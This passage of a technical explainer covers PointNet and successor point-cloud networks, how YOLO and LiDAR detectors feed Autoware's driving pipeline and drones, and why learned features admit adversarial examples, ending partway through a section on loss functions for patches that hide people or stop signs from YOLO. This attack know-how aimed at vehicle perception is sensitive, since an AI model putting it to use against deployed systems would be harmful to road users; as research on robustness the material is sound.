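PointNet's 89.2% accuracy on ModelNet40 matched that of Subvolume, the best earlier voxel network. MVCNN, which classifies 80 rendered images of each object, was slightly better at 90.1%. Qi and colleagues suggest that rendered images preserve fine details that PointNet loses. PointNet needed far less computation, with 440 million arithmetic operations per object against 3.6 billion for Subvolume and 62 billion for MVCNN. On a single graphics card, it classified about 1,000 objects, or a million points, per second. Its computation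 grows in proportion to the number of points, whereas a voxel network's grows with the cube of the grid's resolution. Most of PointNet's 3.5 million weights belong to the T-Nets, since the version without them has 0.8 million.

Qi and colleagues then damaged the test clouds at random, using the version without T-Nets. When half of the 1,024 points were missing, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points if the remaining points were spread evenly over the object, and by 3.8 if they were chosen at random. In a similar test, the accuracy of VoxNet, a network that sorts the points into a 32 × 32 × 32 grid, fell from 86.3% to 46.0%. PointNet's accuracy stayed above 80% even when outliers scattered through the sphere made up 20% of the cloud, but only if the network had been trained on clouds with outliers.

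Random deletion must also remove many critical points, so Theorem 2 alone can't explain these results. Density helps explain them because a critical point on a smooth, well-sampled surface usually has close neighbours with almost the same features. When the point is deleted, one of those neighbours supplies the new maximum, so the pooled vector barely changes. In the toy case, p1 had no such neighbour.

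These tests thin out a complete object evenly, but a laser scanner on a road measures only the side facing it. Qi and colleagues came closer to that situation by simulating depth-camera scans from six random viewpoints. PointNet's training data included partial scans, but when it labelled an object's parts, the mean IoU between predicted and true parts was 5.3 percentage points lower for these scans than for complete shapes. Random damage is also milder than damage an attacker has chosen. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* that adding, removing or shifting a small share of the points can greatly degrade such networks.

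### PointNet++, DGCNN and point transformers

Because PointNet processes each point alone and pools over the entire object, it has no intermediate stage that describes parts such as a wheel or a mirror. In 2017 Qi and colleagues added such stages in PointNet++. The network first chooses centre points, each as far as possible from those already chosen. It gathers the points within a fixed radius of each centre, expresses their positions relative to that centre, and summarises each group with a small PointNet. The centres and their summaries form a smaller point cloud, and the network repeats the procedure on it with larger groups. Accuracy on ModelNet40 rose to 90.7%, and to 91.9% when the input included 5,000 points and the direction of the surface at each point.

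Where points are sparse, a small group may contain too few of them to show a pattern. PointNet++ therefore combines groups of several sizes and randomly deletes up to 95% of the points in a cloud during training. With both measures, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when the number of test points dropped from 1,024 to 256. A version with one group size and no random deletion in training failed on sparse clouds. The original PointNet without T-Nets was fairly robust because it relies on overall shape.

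DGCNN, from Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds*, connects each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and computes a new feature vector for it:

xᵢ′ = max h(xᵢ, xⱼ − xᵢ), with the maximum over all neighbours j

The first argument of h is the point's position, and the second is the neighbour's position relative to it. If h ignores the second argument, the formula treats each point on its own, as PointNet does. After each layer, DGCNN finds new neighbours by comparing features, so points with similar roles can become neighbours even when they are far apart, such as those on two legs of a table. DGCNN reached 92.9% accuracy with 1,024 points. Its accuracy held up reasonably well when half the points were removed, but fell sharply below 512. Wang and colleagues measured 27.2 milliseconds for one pass through DGCNN, 16.6 for PointNet and 163.2 for PointNet++.

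PointNet++ and DGCNN also use max pooling, so some points affect their output more than others. However, their features describe neighbourhoods of points, so removing one point can change the features of several others.

Transformers replace the maximum over neighbours with attention, a weighted sum whose weights the network computes from the points' features and relative positions. *Point Transformer* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) applies attention to each point's 16 nearest neighbours. Its output still doesn't depend on the order of the points, and its classifier averages the final features instead of taking their maximum. It scored 93.7% on ModelNet40.

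*Point Transformer V3* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives up strict independence from the order of the points. It sorts them along space-filling curves, which wind through space so that neighbours on the curve are usually neighbours in space. Qi and colleagues had rejected sorting as unstable. Some true neighbours still end up far apart in the list, so the network uses four different curves, since a pair separated on one may be close on another. Because approximate neighbours are enough, the network no longer has to search for exact ones, which took 28% of the second version's running time. It can relate 1,024 points to each other instead of 16, while running 3.3 times as fast and using about a tenth of the memory. It is designed to label the points of whole scenes, and a variant, *Point Transformer V3 Extreme* (2024), won that year's Waymo challenge for labelling driving scenes.

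### Where PointNet stands in 2026

Kamal and colleagues compiled published accuracies on ModelNet40 and on ScanObjectNN, a benchmark of real indoor scans with 15 classes.

| Network | ModelNet40 (%) | ScanObjectNN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.2 | 68.2 |
| PointNet++ | 90.7 | 77.9 |
| DGCNN | 93.5 | 78.1 |
| PointMLP | 94.5 | 85.7 |
| OmniVec | 96.6 | 96.1 |

DGCNN's score in this table comes from clouds of 2,048 points. OmniVec (2023) also learns from other kinds of data, such as images, and recent networks that train on less varied data score somewhat lower than it does. *MS-Point* (2026) reports 94.3% on ModelNet40 and 90.4% on ScanObjectNN. On ModelNet40, PointNet mislabels about 267 of the 2,468 test objects, and OmniVec mislabels about 84.

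The gap is much wider on real scans, partly because of clutter. According to *Efficient RWKV-based Representation Learning for 3D Point Clouds* (2026), PointNet correctly classifies 79.2% of ScanObjectNN's objects when the scans contain only the object, but 73.3% when they include some background. Point-MAE, a transformer from 2022, classifies 88.3% correctly without background and 90.0% with it. Max pooling may contribute to PointNet's drop, since a single background point can replace a maximum that came from the object.

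Part of PointNet's deficit may also come from the way researchers trained it in 2016. For *Pointy*, Szafer, Kraft and Belter (2026) retrained eight existing networks under identical conditions, and PointNet reached 91.6% on ModelNet40, level with PointMLP and ahead of every transformer. On ScanObjectNN it scored 80.3%, second among the existing networks to PointNet++ at 81.7%. These results are weaker evidence because Szafer and colleagues report the best test score from each training run, acknowledge that their simple training schedule may put transformers at a disadvantage, and list exactly the same size and amount of computation for PointNet and PointNet++, which suggests an error in at least one entry. Their ScanObjectNN scores also appear to come from an easier version of the benchmark than the 68.2% above, since they count 2,890 scans and the hardest version has about 15,000.

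ModelNet40 scores are now of little use for comparing good classifiers. *SLNet* (2026) reaches 93.6% with only 140,000 weights, a twenty-fifth of PointNet's, and scores almost a point higher on a version of the benchmark with corrected labels and no ambiguous objects. Kamal and colleagues warn that common classes dominate these scores and that accuracy on rare ones is often below 50%. High accuracy on clean point clouds doesn't imply robustness either. In *A Robust Point Cloud Analysis Framework Inspired By Primary Visual Cortex* (2026), PointMLP's accuracy falls from 93.2% to as little as 37.8% when the point density changes.

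PointNet is now used mostly as a component of larger networks. Point-BERT, a transformer from 2022, divides a point cloud into small patches and uses a small PointNet to turn each patch into a feature vector. Szafer and colleagues do much the same in their transformer. Some detectors that process laser scans in vehicles use PointNet-style encoders in a similar way.

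## Where the two networks sit in vehicles and drones

The boxes and labels that YOLO and PointNet produce pass through several more programs before they affect how a vehicle or drone moves, and any of these programs may correct an error or pass it on. Meka, Gutha and colleagues (2026) describe the usual sequence in a self-driving car as sensing, localization, perception, planning and control. Localization works out where the vehicle is, perception finds what is around it, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

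Autoware is an open-source driving system with public documentation, so outsiders can follow this sequence in detail. The Autoware Foundation says the system is used on 30 types of vehicle, in 20 countries and by 500 companies. The details below apply to version 2.0.0.

### From sensor to steering in Autoware

With its default settings, Autoware processes the LiDAR point cloud in two separate branches. In one, a neural network called CenterPoint outputs 3D boxes with classes and scores, and Autoware drops boxes with scores below 0.35. The other branch, which uses no neural network, removes the ground and all points that match a stored map, groups the remaining points by distance and turns each group on a lane into an unlabelled object. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing ahead of the vehicle may therefore appear twice, as a labelled box and as an unlabelled object.

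According to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the default setup uses cameras only for traffic lights. The map gives each light's approximate position in the image, and YOLOX, a YOLO version that the Chinese company Megvii released in 2021, finds the exact position. A separate classifier then reads the colour. In an optional setup that combines cameras and LiDAR, YOLOX also detects road users, and each LiDAR cluster takes the class of the YOLOX box it falls into. If YOLOX misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian's cluster gets no class from the camera, but its points remain in the LiDAR data.

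*Edge AIのためのDNN推論処理の最適化*, a 2023 slide deck from TIER IV, which develops Autoware software, highlights YOLOX's permissive Apache licence as important to the company. An older edition of Autoware's *tensorrt yolox* describes a small sample model with non-maximum suppression (NMS) built in at fixed thresholds.

Autoware then combines the detectors' results. Earlier versions used an object merger, which waited for the slower of two detectors and produced nothing for a frame if one result was missing. One optional setup still uses mergers, but in most others the tracker now combines the results. It accepts up to 12 lists of detections, with settings for how much to trust each one. For instance, a detection from the clustering branch can start a new track, but the tracker ignores the branch's estimates of size and orientation.

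For each batch of detections, the tracker predicts the current positions of the objects it is already tracking, matches them with the new detections, and updates their positions and speeds. It deletes old tracks and starts new ones for unmatched detections. By default, it publishes the result ten times per second. The tracker does not immediately drop a pedestrian whom CenterPoint misses in one frame, so the number of frames an attack affects matters as well as its success in any single frame.

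A prediction module then uses the lanes on the map to estimate where each tracked object will go. Planning receives these predicted paths, the states of the traffic lights, a grid that marks blind spots, and the obstacle points. Autoware's *Perception component design* defines obstacle points as points from anything the vehicle must steer around or stop for, whether or not a detector has recognised it. A pedestrian the detector misses may therefore still cause the vehicle to brake. According to Autoware's *Architecture 1.0*, planning then passes a trajectory to control, which sends commands to the vehicle.

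### PointPillars: a small PointNet in every column

PointNet is seldom the whole LiDAR module because it labels a single object that another component has already separated from the scene. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2017) note in *Frustum PointNets for 3D Object Detection from RGB-D Data* that finding the objects is the hard part, since the computation needed to search a 3D space grows with the cube of the resolution.

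Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018), in *PointPillars*, gave PointNet a smaller job. It only summarises the points in one vertical column, or pillar, and an image network then does the detecting. Their encoder for cars works as follows:

1. Divide the ground into squares 16 centimetres wide. An area of 70.4 by 80 metres gives 440 × 500 = 220,000 pillars, about 97% of them empty. Keep at most 12,000 pillars that contain points and at most 100 points in each, choosing at random if there are more.
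2. Describe each point by nine numbers: its x, y and z coordinates, the strength of the echo, its distance from the average position of the pillar's points in all three directions, and its distance from the pillar's centre in x and y.
3. Turn the nine numbers into 64 features with a single layer that uses the same weights for every point.
4. For each feature, keep only the largest value among the pillar's points.
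5. Put the resulting vector of 64 numbers back at the pillar's place on the ground.

For example, take a pillar centred on x = 20.08 and y = 5.04, with three points whose average position is (20.04, 5.08, −0.60). A point at (20.02, 5.06, −1.00) with an echo strength of 0.3 becomes:

(20.02, 5.06, −1.00, 0.3, −0.02, −0.02, −0.40, −0.06, 0.02)

Steps 3 and 4 are PointNet's max h(x) with a much smaller h and no T-Nets. Each pillar therefore has its own critical points, at most 64 of them. The guarantee that other points don't matter is weaker than in PointNet, because deleting any point usually shifts the pillar's average position, which changes three of the nine inputs for every remaining point.

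Step 5 produces a picture of the scene from above, with 64 values per cell instead of a colour image's three. An ordinary convolutional network can process it much as YOLO processes a photograph. Lang and colleagues measured 16.2 milliseconds for a complete pass, including 1.3 for the encoding. The encoder of VoxelNet, an earlier detector that applied PointNets to small 3D boxes, took 190 milliseconds. The timings come from a desktop graphics card and cover only about a tenth of each scan, the part also visible to the front camera. Even without an attacker, the network easily confused pedestrians with poles and tree trunks. *AFDet* (2020), a later detector, reused Lang and colleagues' encoder because it was fast.

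### CenterPoint: objects as peaks on a map

The first version of PointPillars placed anchor boxes on this overhead picture at two orientations, 0 and 90 degrees, neither of which fits a turning car well. *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2020) replaced the anchors with points, which have no orientation. Its detector, CenterPoint, can use either a PointPillars or a VoxelNet encoder. An older Autoware page describes its version of CenterPoint as based on PointPillars. Autoware's current standard model divides a square 153.6 metres wide into a 480 × 480 grid of 32-centimetre cells.

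For each class, CenterPoint computes a heatmap, a grid of scores between 0 and 1. During training, the target is a smooth bump at the centre of every real object. In use, each cell that scores higher than its eight neighbours counts as a detected object, and its score is the confidence. At the same cell, the network also predicts the exact position of the centre, its height above the ground, and the size, heading and speed of the object. An optional second stage refines the box using features from the centres of its four sides. Replacing anchors with centres raised mAP by 3 to 4 points with several encoders.

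According to the same Autoware page, the "existence probability" attached to each object is only the network's classification confidence. Later modules can therefore receive a high probability for an object that isn't there.

### Frustum PointNets: a camera chooses the points

Qi, Liu and colleagues use a camera detector to search for objects. A rectangle in an image corresponds to a frustum in space, a pyramid with its tip cut off, which widens with distance from the camera. If the detector draws a box around a pedestrian, the pedestrian's points must lie in the corresponding frustum, possibly along with points from a bicycle in front and a wall behind.

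One PointNet scores how likely each point in the frustum is to belong to the object, and the software discards the low-scoring points. A small alignment network then estimates the object's true centre, and another PointNet outputs the size, position and heading of the 3D box. In a test on cars with correct image boxes supplied, 74.3% of the 3D boxes were accurate when the software discarded those points, compared with 33.5% when it kept them.

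The camera detector in a frustum system can be any model that outputs boxes and classes, so YOLO would fit, although Qi and colleagues used a different one. When the detector missed an object because of darkness or an obstruction, the system found no 3D object either, however many laser points the object had. The first PointNet also takes the detector's class as an input, so a wrong label can affect which points it keeps. A patch that hides a person from the detector would be enough to remove that person from a frustum system's output, but not from Autoware's, because Autoware's default LiDAR branches don't depend on the camera in this way.

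### Apollo, openpilot and carmakers' own systems

Baidu's Apollo is the other large open driving platform. The version 6.0 edition of its *Lidar Perception* lists PointPillars as the main LiDAR detector, and the version 7.0 edition introduces Mask-Pillars, a modified PointPillars that finds more obstacles. Apollo's code also includes YOLO-type detectors for camera images.

Newer Apollo releases have moved towards larger shared models. *Baidu Apollo Open Platform upgraded to version 10.0* (Gopal, 2024) reports that Apollo added a foundation model for driving. The version 11.0 release notes list an upgraded network that maps the surroundings from above and estimates which parts of space are occupied. Baidu's robotaxis do not necessarily run any of these published models. The version 9.0 release notes describe that version's models as intended for research.

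Openpilot, the open driver-assistance software from comma.ai, uses the company's own network to predict a driving path and the position of the car ahead directly from camera images, without a YOLO detector. Autoware also supports such networks. Its *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes one that turns six camera images directly into a trajectory, but the default launch files don't include it. Because such a network has no list of boxes from which an attacker could remove a pedestrian, an attack would have to change the trajectory itself.

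Most carmakers do not publish the architecture of their perception networks, so a successful attack on a public YOLO model is not evidence that a particular car has the same weakness. A model's availability does not show who uses it either. NVIDIA's *PointPillars Model Card* describes its version as ready for commercial use but names no car that runs it.

### YOLO on drones

A drone has to lift its computer and power it from the same battery that keeps it in the air. *Unifying ground and air* (Zia, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) lists limited energy and processing power among the main constraints on drones. Suppose a small drone needs 150 watts to hover and can fly for 30 minutes. A 15-watt computer would shorten the flight to about 27 minutes, before counting its weight. A 300-watt workstation graphics card would use twice as much power as the rotors.

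Small models suit such computers, and their speed also matters for safety. At the CPU speeds Ultralytics measured, a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 0.4 metres while YOLO26n processes one image and 5.3 metres while YOLO26x processes one.

What a wrong detection does depends on the task:

- **Following a target.** The drone turns to keep the target's box in the centre of the image and can judge distance from the box's height. If the box shrinks from 200 pixels to 100, the target is about twice as far away. A false box can therefore pull the drone off course.
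- **Landing.** The detector looks for a pad or marker, or for people on the ground below.
- **Avoiding obstacles.** A box in a single image gives a direction but no reliable distance, so drones usually need stereo cameras or another distance sensor as well.
- **Survey.** The drone counts vehicles or plants, or looks for damage on power lines. If results can wait until after landing, a larger model on the ground can do the work, and an error spoils the data without affecting the flight.

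LiDAR adds weight, cost and power consumption, so drones carry it mainly for tasks that require accurate distances, such as mapping terrain under trees, inspecting power lines and flying in the dark or indoors. A mapping drone may only record its point cloud for later processing. PointNet-style networks affect flight safety only if the drone processes the cloud on board.

Objects seen from the air are often tiny. VisDrone, a collection of 10,209 drone images from 14 cities, has about 35 labelled objects per image. Roughly three quarters of these objects cover fewer than 2,000 pixels, about the area of a square 45 pixels wide. Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026), in *YOLO26 vs. YOLOv8*, trained both models on VisDrone with identical settings and an input size of 640 × 640. At that input size, an object 45 pixels wide in an image 2,000 pixels wide shrinks to a width of about 14 pixels.

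| Size | mAP, YOLOv8 | mAP, YOLO26 | GPU, YOLOv8 (ms) | GPU, YOLO26 (ms) | CPU, YOLOv8 (ms) | CPU, YOLO26 (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 14.9 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 16.9 | 26.8 |
| s | 17.9 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 33.9 | 46.6 |
| m | 20.0 | 21.2 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 77.7 | 102.0 |
| l | 21.4 | 21.5 | 7.4 | 9.0 | 150.3 | 117.8 |
| x | 21.4 | 22.4 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 216.2 | 182.3 |

On aerial images, YOLO26 was slightly more accurate than YOLOv8 at four of the five model sizes. At the smallest size, the most likely choice for a light drone, YOLO26 was less accurate and took 58% longer on the CPU, despite having fewer weights. Both families missed most objects in these images even without an attack, with recall of about 30% for the smallest models and 40% for the largest. On the everyday photographs of PASCAL VOC, YOLO26 was more accurate at every size, by 2.0 to 3.2 points.

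The differences between the two families are small compared with the effect of the test setup. Earlier evaluations of YOLOv8 on VisDrone, which Oguine and colleagues cite, found 22.1 to 27.2 mAP for sizes s to x, about 4 to 6 points above the scores in the table. The timings come from a workstation with an RTX 6000 Ada graphics card, so the speed ranking could change on a drone's own computer.

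## Why learned features can be manipulated

Training fits the weights of YOLO and PointNet to labelled examples, without anyone specifying features such as wheels or faces. A network may come to rely on any pattern that helps predict the labels. Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that researchers have not agreed on why this leaves networks open to attack. Several partial explanations have experimental support, though some fit images better than point clouds.

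### Small changes that add up

The simplest explanation needs only a linear score, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

YOLO's usual input of 640 × 640 pixels with three colour values each gives n = 1,228,800. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.0001, some positive and some negative, and an attacker may change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.0314. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker increases every value with a positive weight and decreases every value with a negative one. Each change adds only about 0.000003, but they all push the same way:

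0.0314 × 0.0001 × 1,228,800 ≈ 3.9

If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the changes cancel out. The typical shift then grows with the square root of n, which is about 1,109. If all the weights are the same size, it comes to:

0.0314 × 0.0001 × 1,109 ≈ 0.0035

The aligned change and the random noise alter every value by the same amount, so their L₂ and L∞ distances are identical, but the aligned change shifts the score about 1,100 times as much. Suppose the score is YOLO's raw score for "person" and equals 2, which σ converts to a confidence of 0.88. The aligned change lowers the score by 3.9, which reduces the confidence to 0.13. This is below a threshold of 0.25, so the software drops the box. The random noise would typically change the confidence by about 0.0004.

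Random-noise tests are therefore useful for checking whether a network tolerates a noisy sensor, but they are a poor guide to its security. In the example, a random pattern that raised the score by ten times the typical amount would turn up about once in 10²³ attempts, and it would still achieve less than 1% of the aligned shift. An attacker with the weights can compute the right signs from a single gradient.

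Goodfellow and colleagues, who proposed this explanation, tested it on handwritten digits. A linear classifier's error rate in distinguishing 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% after one step of the fast gradient sign method. The step changed pixels by a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits. After ordinary training, a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of such adversarial digits. Training with two kinds of random noise barely changed the error rate (86.2% and 90.4%), but training a similar network on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

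Patches show the same contrast. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) placed patches on objects in COCO photographs and measured YOLOv5's mAP, which was 58.9 with plain grey patches, 60.1 with random noise and 23.6 with their optimised pattern.

Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers keep them close to linear because this makes them easier to train. Small changes to a few thousand inputs can be enough to mislead a network. Images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels and three color values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and saw its accuracy fall from 94.1% to 0.7% when each value could change by up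 to 8/255. A cloud of 1,024 points also has 3,072 coordinates, although PointNet doesn't simply add up its inputs, since max pooling ignores most of the points' features.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a newer, geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started with images of random noise and adjusted them until a CIFAR-10 network assigned a given class, such as "cat", a probability above 90%. The resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas real photographs of one class varied along only about 10 by the same measure. If the inputs that the network confidently labels "cat" fill nearly the whole space, any photograph of a dog is probably close to one of them.

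If this explanation is right, networks with lower-dimensional classes should be harder to fool, and Salvatore and colleagues confirmed this across 18 networks. This is a correlation, so adversarial training might reduce the dimension and improve robustness through separate mechanisms. Even in the most robust networks they tested, the classes had a far higher dimension than real photographs do.

### Useful patterns that people don't notice

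Neither of these explanations says which patterns a network has learned. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial examples often exploit real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

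E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it remains useful after the attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but small changes to the input can make it indicate the wrong one. For example, the shape of an ear may be a robust sign of a cat. A faint texture might predict "cat" equally well, but an attacker could reverse it with changes too small for people to notice. Ordinary training rewards both features in the same way.

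To check that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They used a trained network to add a small adversarial change towards another class to each ordinary photograph, then labelled the photograph as that class. A picture of a dog could be labelled "cat" even though only the adversarial change linked it to that class. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

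| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with a random new label | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, with the same new label for the whole class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row reports the hardest test, because if every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will misclassify real dogs. The new networks must have learned the hidden changes, and these must resemble patterns in real photographs. Crawford and colleagues repeated both tests on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

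A companion experiment has replicated less well. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a training set containing mainly robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, such a classifier kept 42.2% accuracy against changes of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. They found that non-robust features had re-emerged in the new classifier, so cleaning the training data is not a substitute for adversarial training.

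In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether non-robust features are generally useful. They trained networks on images containing only these features, using either labels or one of three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. In the worst case, a network reached only 31% of the accuracy it achieved with ordinary images, compared with 79% for robust features. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular way of training. This limitation matters less for YOLO and PointNet, since both normally learn from labels and could pick up the same shortcuts.

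Some adversarial examples don't use shared features. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether examples made for the original also changed the copies' outputs. At a perturbation size of 3/255, about 40% of the successful examples had almost no effect on the copies. These "bugs" depend on one network's particular weights. At 8/255, they made up only 0.2% of successful examples. When they deliberately created bugs and then slightly cropped, rotated and colour-shifted the images, the network returned to the correct label about 86% of the time. An attack on a moving vehicle's camera would therefore probably have to rely on features rather than bugs.

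Non-robust features can cause errors without any attacker. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a standard network mislabelled 2,140 of 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs that an adversarially trained one got right. Any two networks disagree on some images, but the standard network labelled 31.8% of these photographs correctly after fine detail was removed, which suggests that the detail had caused those errors. Only the standard network was right on another 5,002 photographs. Non-robust features therefore help more often than they hurt, and a developer who removes them usually loses accuracy.

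Gorton and Lewis attribute the problem to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. Changing the amount of superposition in small test networks changed their robustness, and adversarial training reduced superposition in a full-sized image classifier. This explanation could be compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' account. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training removes non-robust features because keeping them is a disadvantage, so the remaining features overlap less.

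All of these experiments used images or small test networks. They make it plausible that PointNet also relies on patterns in the points that people would ignore, but they don't demonstrate it.

### Pixels outside the box

Detectors learn regularities such as that cars are usually on roads and boats on water. Later YOLO versions lack the fully connected layers of the 2015 network, but each convolutional layer still widens the area of the image that influences a grid cell, so by the last layer a cell's output depends on pixels far beyond the object.

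*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) measured this reliance by pasting objects from COCO photographs onto new backgrounds that contained no other detectable objects. YOLO26M, the medium-sized YOLO26, missed about 2.6 times as many objects as in the original photographs, while its false detections fell by 48%. Its average precision stayed at 93% of the original level, so that metric reflected little of the increase in missed objects. The four other detectors tested also missed more objects and reported fewer false ones.

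Pasting can leave visible traces, but Zlotnikov and colleagues found the same pattern in unmodified photographs of objects in unusual settings. They attribute the missed objects mainly to detectors forming fewer candidate boxes rather than to lower confidence. An unfamiliar background therefore has an effect similar to a weak hiding attack, even though nobody has optimised it to fool the detector.

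Detectors can rely on pixels outside an object, though the object itself matters more. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) searched for the smallest set of pixels that produces a given detection when the rest of the image is masked. About 62% of these sets lay at least partly outside the bounding box. It then blurred, shifted or otherwise disturbed the pixels in one step, without optimising the change. For YOLOv11, this removed the detection in 7.8% of cases when the pixels were inside the box and 3.3% when they were outside. RT-DETR, a transformer detector, lost at most 0.1% of its detections either way, so the dependence varies widely between designs.

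Pixels far from an object disrupt its detection much more when an attacker optimises them. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) cut YOLOv3's mean average precision (mAP) from 55.4 to 13.8 with an optimised patch that did not need to cover the objects.

So far, developers can only partly reduce detectors' reliance on context. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019) introduced a training method that limits YOLOv2's use of context and made it less susceptible to such attacks. According to the same paper, there was no straightforward way to stop fast detectors from using context, even by sacrificing accuracy. Zlotnikov and colleagues trained a detector on objects with varied backgrounds, which improved its results on both original and altered images but recovered only part of the lost performance.

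When PointNet is used as a classifier, the only context it receives is stray background points. PointPillars is more like YOLO because its convolutional network processes the whole overhead map, so points beside a car can affect the score of the car's box.

### Rehearsing on a substitute

An attacker who can't obtain the weights of a vehicle's network may still have access to a similar network. Anyone can download YOLO weights and several of the LiDAR detectors used in open driving software. If a drone maker installs a downloaded model unchanged, the attacker has the exact weights and doesn't need an attack that transfers between models. If the company has trained the model further on its own images, the attacker can develop the attack on the public version and hope that enough of the original features remain for it to work.

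Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial changes transfer between networks because networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change whose direction aligns with one network's weights partly aligns with another's. They found that when a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, the two models chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

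Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples made with one network fool others because the networks share non-robust features. They trained five network designs on the pictures made with ResNet-50, which look mislabelled to people. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

Both explanations imply that the training method matters more than the exact architecture. Li and colleagues found that attacks on image classifiers transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same architecture trained by different methods. The size of the change also matters, since the bugs that Crawford and colleagues identified were common only among very small changes, while a visible patch can make much larger ones.

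Zhu and colleagues measured transfer between detectors with patches placed on the objects. Lower mAP means a stronger attack.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 58.9 | 47.0 | 56.9 |
| AdvPatch, optimised on YOLOv5 | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| AdvAD, optimised on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |

Neither patch was made using SSD, another single-pass detector, yet AdvAD reduced its mAP by 24.8 points relative to grey, and AdvPatch by 19.4. AdvAD was optimised on two models, which probably explains some of the difference because its pattern can't depend on the quirks of one, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

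An adversarial attack is most likely to transfer to a model it wasn't developed on when that model performs the same task and learned from similar labelled data, and when the attacker can make a large change to the input, optimised on several models. Transfer is less likely when the change is tiny and optimised on only one model, or when the target model was trained in a different way. For example, a patch made to lower YOLO's scores may well fail against a driving network that outputs a path instead of bounding boxes.

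Attacks on point clouds are harder to transfer from one network to another. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*, tested six earlier attacks optimised on PointNet. On ModelNet40, with the tighter of two limits on how far points could move, the attacks fooled PointNet in at least 94% of cases but three other networks in only 1 to 38%. On the real scans of ScanObjectNN, the highest rate against the other networks was 54%. Tang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to changes that overfit the gradients of the substitute network, here PointNet. The networks also process points very differently, so an attack on PointNet's critical points may miss the features used by a network built on neighbourhoods or attention.

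## Making YOLO miss, invent or mislabel objects

An attack on YOLO is optimised to raise or lower a chosen number, and that choice can decide whether the attack works. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made several patches for hiding people from YOLOv2 and tested them on the same photographs. YOLOv2 still found 78% of the people when the patch had been optimised to lower one of its scores, but 26% when the patch had been optimised to lower a different one.

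### Hiding: push every box down

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, wanted YOLOv2 to overlook a stop sign. Their loss is a single number:

J(x) = max P(s, b, "stop sign"), with the maximum over all grid cells s and boxes b

Here x is the image with the altered sign, and P is the probability of a stop sign in box b of cell s. J is the highest value of P across YOLOv2's 1,805 boxes. The attack changes the pattern on the sign until J falls below the detection threshold.

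The pedestrian's box in the earlier example, which scored 0.72, disappears if its confidence falls below about 0.28, or if its confidence and "person" probability both fall just below 0.5.

The loss uses the maximum score because lowering one box's score is not enough. In the earlier example, three "car" boxes have scores of 0.72, 0.65 and 0.40, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes the second. If an attack lowers only the first score, to 0.20, NMS no longer deletes the second box, which becomes the detection. An attack that minimises the maximum lowers the first score to 0.65, then the first two together to 0.40, then all three until they are below 0.25.

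Thys and colleagues compared three versions of this objective, which lowered the highest objectness score, the highest "person" probability, or the highest product of the two.

| Patch on the person | People still detected (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 87.1 |
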